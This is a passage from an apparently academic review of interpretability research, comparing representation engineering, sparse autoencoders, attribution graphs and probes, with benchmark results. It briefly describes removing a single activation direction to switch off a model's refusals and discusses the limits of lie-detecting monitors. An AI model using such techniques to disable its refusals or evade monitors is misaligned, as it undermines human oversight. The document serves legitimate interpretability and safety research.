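A second argument is that a direction can predict a behaviour without being the one that causes it. Suppose a layer represents lying along (1,0) and formality along (0.6,0.8). A good probe for lying should ignore formality, so it has to be at right angles to the formality direction, as (0.8,−0.6) is. But adding (0.8,−0.6) to an activation raises lying by 1.25 and lowers formality by 0.75, because 1.25 × (1,0) − 0.75 × (0.6,0.8) = (0.8,−0.6). Adding (1,0) would change only lying. The title of one forum post, *The best vector for probing is not the best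 vector for steering*, states the general problem, though people discussing it disagreed about which vector suits which task. Steering experiments, of which Zou and colleagues ran many, partly answer this argument, but a successful one does not show how the model uses the direction.

The mechanistic programme's supporters also hope that knowing how a model computes its answers will let them predict what it would do on inputs nobody has tried, as knowledge of molecules lets physicists predict where the gas law fails. The trouble with the Chinchilla circuit suggests that this hope is still largely unrealised.

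### Sparse autoencoders

All of these hopes depend on finding the right parts, and superposition had made neurons a poor choice. In October 2023, the same month as *Representation Engineering*, Anthropic published a possible solution in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

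Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition by forcing most neurons, in some cases all but one, to stay inactive. The neurons that remained active were still polysemantic, because training favours a neuron that responds to several features when this lowers the loss. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model is right whenever that feature appears and otherwise has to guess among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always has to guess between two words, but its average loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a language model whose neurons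 each have one meaning, although other researchers later returned to the idea with models that have very few connections.

Instead, they left the model alone and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite its activations. The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and calculates a strength for each of thousands of candidate features:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

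Here Wₑ is a grid of learned weights, and b and bₑ are learned offsets. Because of the ReLU, each feature is either off or present with some positive strength. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features that are on:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a unit-length direction in the model's activation space, and together these directions form the SAE's dictionary. The sum is almost the same as the one Elhage and colleagues used to describe superposition, except that the SAE has to learn both the directions and the strengths.

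The training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The reconstruction error is small when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The sparsity penalty rises with the total strength of the features. The researcher chooses the weight λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6), the offset b is zero and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly with the first two directions, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or with the third alone, at strength 2. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the SAE uses a single feature. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

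The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate a feature's strength, which is known as feature suppression. If λ is 0.2, the loss for the single feature is lowest at a strength of 1.9 instead of 2. A contributor to *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion prompted by Hendrycks's 2025 criticism of the method, lists feature suppression among the known problems with SAEs and mentions several partial solutions. The same list includes the more worrying problem that two SAEs trained from different random starting points do not find the same features.

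Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the layer's 512 neurons, though their largest had 131,072. Recovering 4,096 feature strengths from 512 neuron values would normally be impossible, and it can work here only because nearly all the strengths are zero. More powerful algorithms exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the model cannot read. An SAE is built much like the layer it studies, so the features it can recover should be similar to those the layer can read.

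The features in the dictionary have no labels, so a researcher has to look at the texts that activate a feature, guess what they have in common, and check the guess against the feature's effect on the model's output. These effects are a useful independent test because they aren't used to train the SAE. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working, like test error elsewhere in machine learning, but found none that satisfied them. They also took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description, though they thought the similar features they found in different models were evidence for the first view.

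SAEs therefore also rely on human judgement, but at a later stage. In representation engineering, the researcher's idea of honesty determines which direction the method finds. An SAE gives the researcher thousands of directions, and the researcher then has to decide whether any of them represents honesty. The method can find directions the researcher didn't expect, but the researcher can still label them wrongly.

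### Two programmes with the same unit

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) started from the same hypothesis as Bricken and colleagues, that a network assigns its features to directions in activation space and not to individual neurons. Features that researchers have found with SAEs include literal or figurative hedging and genres of music that express discontent. In 2024 Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the number of features found there at over 30 million in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent of them.

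Anthropic also released Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which researchers had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. To amplify a feature, researchers add more of its direction to the activations, just as they would add a steering vector. They take the feature's direction from a dictionary, but would find a steering vector for the bridge by comparing texts about it with texts about something else.

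The contrast Zou and colleagues drew in October 2023 between neurons and representations was therefore already partly out of date. Their plain-language summary describes mechanistic work as concerned with "node to node connections". That was a fair description of *Zoom In*, and Anthropic still ultimately wanted to explain connections. But an SAE feature is a pattern across many neurons, so in Barack and Krakauer's terms the mechanistic programme had adopted a largely Hopfieldian unit for a Sherringtonian purpose. Two differences remained. SAEs found directions without a concept chosen in advance, and Anthropic's researchers meant to connect those directions into circuits, whereas Zou and colleagues meant to use theirs immediately for monitoring and control.

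The boundary of representation engineering was also vague. Hendrycks, who posts on the AI Alignment Forum as Dan H, later explained that "representation" in the name covers weights as well as activations, and that many of the field's best-performing methods, such as LoRRA, change the weights. That definition is broad enough to include everything that circuit researchers study.

A 2024 dispute over credit shows how close the two supposedly opposed programmes had come. The forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reported that removing one direction from a model's activations could switch off its refusals. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, worked on it. Hendrycks and Zou complained that the post did not cite very similar experiments in the 2023 paper. They argued that a researcher who can strengthen refusal by adding a direction can weaken it by subtracting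 the same direction. Hendrycks reported that Nanda agreed the earlier work was "highly relevant" and promised to cite it.

### Was it just a linear probe?

Ryan Greenblatt liked the general approach of *Representation Engineering*, but he wrote the most careful early criticism of it, *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*. In *The Road To Honest AI*, Scott Alexander had called *Representation Engineering* a great new paper and presented it as one of two routes to AI that does not lie. Greenblatt thought Alexander had greatly overstated what was new in the results. Alexander had compared the method with a search for individual neurons that reveal what a model is thinking, which probably works badly. Greenblatt argued that the natural comparison was with a linear probe, one of the best-known techniques in the field.

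He saw little advantage for reading in that comparison. In the experiment on utility, an ordinary linear classifier identified the concept just as well as the new method, though he warned against drawing much from one experiment. He was also unimpressed that the method needed no labels, because the researcher still has to build a set of texts that differ mainly in the right concept, which he thought was much like labelling the data.

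The ordinary classifier was less useful for control, because its direction had hardly affected the model's behaviour. Here Greenblatt wanted a comparison with fine-tuning, which developers already use to change how models behave. They fine-tune either on examples of good answers or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. As far as he could tell, Zou and colleagues had not compared their methods with either. He expected representation engineering to need fewer examples but doubted that this mattered very much.

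He also questioned what the honesty direction represents. Reading it may reveal whether the text so far contains a lie. Adding it may make the model continue as though it had already lied or read a lie, much as a prompt full of lies tends to produce more of them. Neither is the same as detecting that the model is about to lie, which is what a safety monitor most needs to do. This objection is more serious than the one about probes, since a better method for finding the direction would not remove it. A study could begin to address it by testing whether the direction becomes active before a model lies in a text that contains no earlier lies.

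Greenblatt still considered the paper useful. It gave a clear framework for using simple classifiers to detect things like power-seeking, combined reading with control so that researchers could use each to check the other, and extended Burns and colleagues' evidence that labels are sometimes unnecessary. He agreed that top-down techniques could be highly useful, and thought it at least plausible that simple classifiers would catch bad behaviour that other methods miss.

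Greenblatt noted that Hendrycks had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that researchers can use the direction to edit the model as well as read it. Zou gave a fuller answer in a separate forum discussion. He accepted that representation engineering includes probing, but thought that equating LAT with ordinary probing was an oversimplification. He argued that LAT often uses no labels, that ordinary probes often generalise poorly and fail to control the model, and that much of LAT's success comes from carefully choosing the task and where to read the activations.

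A critic in that discussion replied that monitoring mostly depends on correlation, and that by this measure LAT did worse than ordinary probes on familiar data. If a direction's causal role helps a probe generalise, the difference between the two groups' averages should do better still, because it outperformed LAT in Zou and colleagues' own comparison. That difference is itself an ordinary probe, of the kind produced by a heavy penalty on large weights. Zou's point about choosing the task and the place to read holds despite this reply, but it applies equally to training a probe.

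Others on the forum asked why the control experiments on TruthfulQA compared so few rival methods, and why they omitted inference-time intervention. Zou replied that the comparison would have been unfair because inference-time intervention trains on TruthfulQA questions, while his method used none. He added that his group had tried a released model that used inference-time intervention and that it still did worse than their methods.

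By 2024 Hendrycks seemed less concerned with whether his group's methods were distinctive. When a critic predicted that circuit breakers would be no more robust than probes in a fair test, he conceded that a probe-based detector might perform about as well. He cared much less about a method's aesthetics than about its performance. By that standard, Greenblatt had asked for the right comparisons.

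### How much of a model had anyone explained?

Mechanistic researchers faced questions about performance too, some from people who wanted the field to succeed. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 forum dialogue, opens with a sceptic describing the field as "bottom-up or substantial reverse engineering style interp". The participants then adopt the definition that soon circulated under Greenblatt's name. They use "bottom-up" as an ordinary description of the programme, and the field's defender accepts it.

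He also accepted that the work was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. He argued that models could have turned out to be an incomprehensible mess, but evidently had not, since they contain structures such as induction heads and neurons that respond to French text. The sceptics doubted even these examples. A model has several French neurons, and they can't all be doing the same thing. Each may have a more specific and important job that the description "it responds to French" leaves out.

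Much of the discussion concerned a way to measure how much an explanation captures. A researcher replaces a component with its average output and records how much the model's loss, its error in predicting text, increases. The researcher then replaces the component with a short program that does only what the explanation describes. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 4.0 with the average and 3.8 with the program, the explanation recovers 20 per cent of the difference. One sceptic guessed that "they do induction" was less than 1 per cent of an explanation of induction heads. The defender questioned the number, and the participants settled on 10 to 20 per cent for a program that does strict induction. The defender's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. Researchers had recovered 77 per cent of its effect with a loose explanation,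 but only 30 to 40 per cent with a more specific one.

One sceptic proposed that an explanation of a large model should capture about 99 per cent of its performance. Most of a language model's improvement over crude word statistics comes from basic things like grammar, which small models also learn. By the sceptic's rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90 per cent could therefore miss every ability that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessors.

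The defender found this compelling but did not accept the threshold. He argued that GPT-4 succeeds at a few crucial points where GPT-3.5 fails, rather than being slightly better everywhere, and that researchers could study those points directly. He would be notably less optimistic if the field really needed 99 per cent, because he expected models to consist largely of heuristics that interact in messy ways. He was fairly pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one, which he thought might require 99.9 per cent.

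His reply is reasonable for someone who wants to explain a particular behaviour, but in making it he gives up much of the best argument for working from the bottom up. Researchers looking for a danger no one has thought of can't decide in advance which crucial points to study, so they need something close to the full list.

The defender also suggested that superposition might cause much of the mess, in which case better SAEs would help. A sceptic agreed that this was coherent but pointed out that it changes the basis for optimism, from results that are already promising to results that would become promising once researchers had solved superposition. The defender admitted that he would be surprised if an SAE reached the precision the sceptics wanted. Even so, the sceptic who opened the dialogue considered the field a reasonable bet for some resources. The sceptics wanted more projects that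 used mechanistic tools for a practical task and compared them with other methods.

### Amodei's essay and attribution graphs

Amodei was far more optimistic in April 2025. He wanted interpretability to become an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, among other problems. He argued that testing behaviour is unreliable for this, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is. He bet strongly that the field would develop such a scan within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried that powerful AI might arrive first, possibly in 2026 or 2027.

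Zou and colleagues had also compared LAT to an MRI scan. The two programmes had similar practical aims but differed on how much researchers needed to know about the network first. In a footnote, Amodei grants that people understand many systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail. Zou and colleagues had taken a similar argument from Anderson.

Amodei acknowledged a gap between finding features and making models safer. As evidence that researchers could close it, he cited an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but it does not show how well those teams would have done without the tools.

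Much of his optimism came from attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published in March 2025. An attribution graph shows how features lead to one another on a single prompt, which a dictionary of features does not. To build one, Anthropic's researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds an activation, whereas the transcoder predicts the output of each layer's neurons, using sparse features that can contribute to several later layers. The researchers then replace the neurons with these features. The resulting model only approximates the original, so they add error terms that make its output match on that prompt. They also hold fixed the pattern of which tokens each attention head draws on.

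With those things fixed, each feature affects later features linearly, which makes its influence easy to calculate. If one feature has strength 2 and its connection to another has weight 0.5, it contributes 1 to the other's input. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next words, and its edges are these contributions. The researchers remove the weakest nodes and edges, group related features by hand and test the result by changing those groups in the original model.

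Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a remembered association. To test the two-step route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those of another place, and the answer changed to that place's capital. A probe for Texas could have shown that the model represented the state somewhere, but not what activated that representation or what it led to.

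In *SAE vs. RepE*, one contributor found it odd that the researchers multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2 in the China version of this test. If the Texas group contained everything the model represents about Texas, multiplying the group by zero should have been enough to remove the concept. The contributor concluded that the features had not separated the concepts cleanly, but praised the researchers for reporting the numbers and not overclaiming. Another possible explanation is self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing Texas features. Under either explanation, the experiment is good evidence that the Texas group influences the answer, but weaker evidence that it makes up the whole Texas step.

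Anthropic's researchers acknowledged the method's limits. The graphs do not explain why an attention head attends to one token rather than another, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The error terms represent computation that the transcoder failed to capture. Each graph covers one prompt, and interpreting it can take hours even when the prompt is short. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

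## How surveys and a first comparison used the labels

While researchers on both sides were borrowing each other's tools, surveys were making "top-down" and "bottom-up" standard terms. Most surveys classed work on circuits as bottom-up and representation engineering as top-down. But they defined the distinction differently, so the same method could be bottom-up in one survey and top-down in another.

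### What each survey put on each side

In their February 2024 survey, *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues called the two views complementary and proposed combining them as "holistic interpretability". They equated the bottom-up view with mechanistic interpretability, in which they included circuits, induction heads, superposition, sparse autoencoders and the study of training, especially grokking. In grokking, a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. The survey equated the top-down view with representation engineering, including principal component analysis, linear classifiers and a technique that uses a language model to put activations into words.

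Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by scale. They associate mechanistic interpretability with neurons and circuits, and representation engineering with whole representations, but their own examples don't fit this division neatly. Under mechanistic interpretability, they list a 2023 study by Campbell, Ren and Guo that starts from a concept, lying, and relies on linear probes, the basic tool of representation engineering. Campbell, Ren and Guo instructed a model to lie, trained probes on its attention heads, and then replaced the heads' activations with ones from honest answers to see whether the output changed. This traced the lying to heads in five layers. Under representation engineering, Zhao and colleagues list work they call reverse engineering. In it, Geva and colleagues analyzed the blocks of neurons between attention layers, found that these blocks promote particular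 concepts in the output, and used this to make a model less toxic.

Two months later, Bereska and Gavves drew the distinction differently in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, which orders approaches from the outside of the model inward. Behavioural methods compare inputs with outputs, and attributional methods estimate how much each part of an input influenced the result. Concept-based methods, which Bereska and Gavves call top-down, look for high-level concepts in a model's representations. Representation engineering, a branch of these methods, also changes the representations it finds. Mechanistic interpretability is bottom-up and, "unlike concept-based interpretability", aims to uncover causal relationships and exact computations.

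This makes the contrast depend on the kind of evidence a researcher seeks, regardless of the size of the parts. It gives the top-down side too little credit, because that work also included causal experiments on concepts. The Othello researchers edited a board position inside the network and watched its moves change, and Zou and colleagues removed and amplified directions. Bereska and Gavves also discuss sparse autoencoders and probes like the one by Burns and colleagues in the same part of their methods chapter.

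By January 2025 the contrast between top-down and bottom-up interpretability was no longer central. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a review by more than two dozen authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups. It mentions the contrast once, in a list of earlier ways to divide the field that also includes causal versus correlational and supervised versus unsupervised methods. The review defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of the mechanisms that let a network generalise, and it counts Zou and colleagues' work as an example.

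That definition keeps the old distinction under other names. Reverse engineering starts from a network's components, while concept-based interpretability starts from a proposed concept. Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because models often don't use the concepts a person would propose. One image classifier recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 gives 2) used a Fourier transform, a way of breaking a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Anyone looking for the usual method of adding and carrying would have found nothing, which makes this a real, if harmless, case of the top-down blind spot described in the previous section.

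A month later, Bartoszcze and colleagues surveyed representation engineering. They call it and mechanistic interpretability "opposing approaches" with the same goal, but concede that the methods are hard to tell apart in practice. Their example is activation patching, a standard tool of circuit research in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to find out which components matter. They treat it as a very fine-grained kind of representation engineering and include it in their catalogue of the field's methods. They also list steering with sparse autoencoders there, although a later chapter compares sparse autoencoders with representation engineering as a rival approach.

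So specialists in each programme classified the other programme's methods as part of their own, which is easy to do when both sets of methods consist of the same few operations on activations.

### Function vectors against in-context vectors

In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared one steering method from each approach. They noted that researchers on each side had tested their steering vectors on their own tasks, and that hardly anyone had compared the two kinds directly. Both methods are meant to replace in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with a single vector that has the same effect.

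Their bottom-up method is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues had introduced. To build one for giving antonyms, the researchers first show the model 100 prompts with ten solved examples each and record the average output of every attention head. They then take 25 prompts and shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They insert one head's average output at a time into these prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. If the probability rises from 10 to 25 per cent, the head has an indirect effect of 0.15. They sum the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects to get the function vector, then add it to one layer about a third of the way through the model.

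The top-down method is the in-context vector, from Liu and colleagues. The researchers write contrastive pairs. For antonyms, both halves of a pair have the same question, but one ends with the right answer and the other with a few random words. The researchers find the main direction along which the activations differ, much as Zou and colleagues do to find a reading vector, and add it at every layer and every token. They don't try to identify which components produce the difference.

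Most of the tests used Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion parameters. The paper mentions seven tasks but describes six. Four have a single correct answer: giving an antonym, giving a synonym, capitalising a word and naming a country's capital. The other two concern tone: responding to a toxic sentence without toxicity, and continuing a negative restaurant or shop review positively. Classifiers judged the outputs for these two. Brumley and colleagues also measured how varied the wording was, because steered models often start to repeat themselves.

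The table gives their figures for three of the tasks. Higher numbers are better in every row.

| Measure | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation, correct (%) | 28.8 | 97.1 | 66.5 |
| Detoxification, not marked unsafe (%) | 67.2 | 40.5 | 96.2 |
| Detoxification, variety of wording | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Sentiment, marked positive (%) | 23.8 | 15.4 | 86.5 |
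| Sentiment, variety of wording | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

The function vector did better on all four tasks with a correct answer, and the in-context vector did better on both tasks where the manner of the output mattered. The function vector made reviews less positive than they were without steering. Its result for detoxification varied by about 33 points either way between runs, so the average means little.

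The figures for detoxification and sentiment exaggerate the in-context vector's success because they come from a trial whose format for the contrastive pairs badly damaged the text. Some outputs were little more than line breaks and the letter A, and the researchers excluded the most repetitive ones from the score. For their main results, they returned to Liu and colleagues' format, which kept the text more fluent but steered it somewhat less. The in-context vector still performed better. The toxicity test is also lenient, since it checks only whether a classifier labels the output unsafe, and a model can pass without preserving anything of the original sentence.

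Brumley and colleagues then placed the word in the middle of an ordinary sentence, without the question-and-answer format. Both vectors became less accurate. The function vector still outperformed the unsteered model on every task, but the in-context vector stopped working on some tasks. They concluded that neither vector is an adequate substitute for in-context learning in general.

The most informative result helps explain why function vectors worked better on some tasks than others. They worked well where the 20 chosen heads had a large combined effect, which was the case for naming capitals but not for detoxification. A few attention heads seem to handle naming a capital, whereas politeness probably depends on much more of the network. The researchers could learn this about the model only because the method identifies components. When an in-context vector fails, researchers get no comparable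 hint of where in the model to look.

### Two programmes or two recipes?

This result does not establish that bottom-up methods suit precise work and top-down methods suit general behaviour, because the two vectors differ in too many respects. The researchers build the function vector from 20 heads, using prompts with ten examples, and add it at a single layer. They build the in-context vector from whole layers, using contrastive pairs, and add it at all layers. They also tried many strengths and numbers of examples for the in-context vector and kept the best for each task. They did not tune the function vector in this way, because changing its strength produced incoherent text and varying the number of prompts took too much computation.

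Both methods' scores depended heavily on these details. With Liu and colleagues' original format, the in-context vector scored 25.9 per cent on capitalisation, slightly worse than no steering. A new format for the pairs raised its score to 66.5 per cent. That gain of about 41 points was larger than the remaining gap of about 31 points between it and the function vector. On the two tasks of manner, the function vector improved by about 10 per cent when the researchers moved it to a middle layer, and by up to 21 per cent when they added it to two middle layers. Part of its weakness on those tasks came from its original position, which Todd and colleagues had chosen for other kinds of task.

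The labels are also open to question. Brumley and colleagues call function vectors bottom-up because the method searches for the heads responsible. But the researcher picks the task in advance and then looks for components that perform it. Sharkey and colleagues would class this as concept-based work. The method also doesn't require knowing what the 20 heads compute or how they pass it on. Brumley and colleagues group function vectors with task vectors, which also compress examples from a prompt, whereas Bartoszcze and colleagues list task vectors under representation engineering. Bartoszcze and colleagues also report that function vectors become more accurate when an average activation is subtracted, a refinement from the steering literature.

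The experiment therefore compares two ways of constructing a vector. A test of the underlying idea would use the same pairs, layers and tuning throughout, and vary only whether the vector comes from causally selected heads or from the whole layer. Even that test would provide little evidence about the mechanistic programme, which mainly aims to explain models rather than steer them. Brumley and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other bottom-up or top-down methods, and ask for a shared benchmark.

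### Who counts as mechanistic?

"Bottom-up" usually served as a synonym for "mechanistic", a word whose meaning was also disputed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of it. In the strictest sense, mechanistic research finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. In a looser technical sense, it is any research that looks at a model's internals. The word can also refer to the work of a particular community, whatever its methods, and in its broadest sense it covers all interpretability research.

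They attribute the confusion to the field's history. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which dominated research on vision in 2020, and the term then marked a real difference in method. When its users turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others had been studying neurons, attention and probes since about 2016 and had run a popular workshop since 2018. The newcomers often came from outside the discipline, drawn by worries about catastrophic risk, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Each community overlooked much of the other's work. In his 2022 guide for beginners, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but classed the paper he credited with the technique as not mechanistic. The technique was two years older than that paper.

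To illustrate established researchers' frustration with the mechanistic newcomers, Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Yonatan Belinkov, who complained that a paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. That paper, by Zou, Hendrycks and their colleagues, was about controlling models through their representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe thus treat it as a product of the mechanistic community, although it had presented itself as the alternative to mechanistic interpretability. This is consistent with their criterion, which is whether a paper's lead authors entered the field through mechanistic or alignment circles. From the older field's perspective, the dispute between top-down and bottom-up took place within one community.

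Saphra and Wiegreffe class sparse autoencoders as a kind of linear probe that needs no labels, and think the old doubt about whether a model uses what a probe finds applies to them too. By late 2024 many established researchers had adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, since students and funders were looking for "mechanistic" work.

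Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to restore a strict meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" by reserving the term for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanation must concern the network itself, not a larger product built around it, such as a chatbot with a search tool. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, not just to convenient idealisations. It must give a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and it must be falsifiable. They intend these conditions to exclude concept-based interpretability, though they add that excluded work can still be useful.

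The demand for a continuous chain matters most. If two programs always give the same answers but reach them by different steps, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count an account of one as a faithful explanation of the other, because the intermediate stages have to match too. A direction for honesty can pass their separate test for being a genuine representation: it carries information about honesty, the model uses that information, and a researcher can alter it so that the model misjudges honesty. But the direction is only one link in the chain, and identifying it does not explain what produced it or how it affects the answer.

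This definition draws a clearer boundary than scale or choice of tools, and it makes sense of Bereska and Gavves's remark about causes. But much well-known mechanistic work doesn't meet it, so taken strictly, it describes what mechanistic researchers are aiming for better than what most of them have produced. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that under an end-to-end standard, induction heads explain only one component, since researchers would still have to show how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns the head's output into a prediction. Anthropic's attribution graphs also have gaps, because they include error terms and leave attention patterns unexplained.

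## Sparse autoencoders tested against probes and steering vectors

Brumley and colleagues compared two vectors, neither of which came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), although SAEs were by then the mechanistic programme's best-known tool. In early 2025 three groups of researchers tested SAEs against older methods on practical tasks, to see whether features that an SAE learns without labels work better than directions built from labelled examples. The SAEs mostly did worse, though how much worse depended heavily on how the researchers chose the features.

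### Steering and detection on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest of the three tests, covering 500 concepts. The concepts came from automatically generated labels for features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, so each concept had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that incorporated it, and 72 ordinary responses served as negative examples.

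The detection test measures how well a method's scores separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some negative texts are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the researchers steer the model towards a concept while it responds to everyday instructions. A second language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and scored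 it on five others.

The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
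| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs did badly, but so did LAT, Zou and colleagues' standard method for representation engineering. It detected concepts about as poorly as the SAEs and steered slightly worse. The difference in means, which compares the two groups' averages, did better, as it had in Zou and colleagues' comparison. However, Wu and colleagues ran LAT on random pairs of activations, without the templates to which Zou attributed much of its success.

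Wu and colleagues raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 by using the training examples, instead of the automatic labels, to choose each feature. This closed about nine-tenths of the gap with the difference in means, so most of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from bad labels rather than a lack of suitable features. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. However, the better-chosen features did not improve steering.

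The detection scores also look less impressive beside the last row, where a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. This is probably because the machine-written texts contain telltale words, so a high score here is weak evidence that a method has found anything in the activations.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on more varied material, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Most of the experiments used the activations of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text, and they repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE probe, they trained a linear classifier on only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

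They expected SAEs to help most when the data were poor. A probe on raw activations can use thousands of numbers and may fit noise in a small sample, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. So they also cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested probes on a different kind of text from the one they were trained on.

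With so many SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the baseline on any given task by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method that did best on validation data for each task, then tested it on new data. They did this with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added to the five. With plentiful data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. When data was scarce or one class was rare, adding them brought no meaningful gain. For flipped labels and changed texts, where validation data would be misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse.

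A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but it scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the texts it was based on but too broad to describe how the feature behaved on other texts.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why. Anthropic's SAE probes used features from the whole text, not just the last token. When Kantamneni's team did the same, the SAEs' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the ordinary probes a comparable ability by letting them learn how much weight to give each token. Similar reversals happened repeatedly, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they recall being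 "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

SAEs had one real success, on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About a quarter of the labels were wrong, judging by the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature that responds to bad grammar did considerably better than a probe trained on the faulty labels. The SAE was trained without the labels, so it had not learned their mistakes.

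### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team, which had invested heavily in SAEs and released Gemma Scope, reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already enable something that simpler methods could not.

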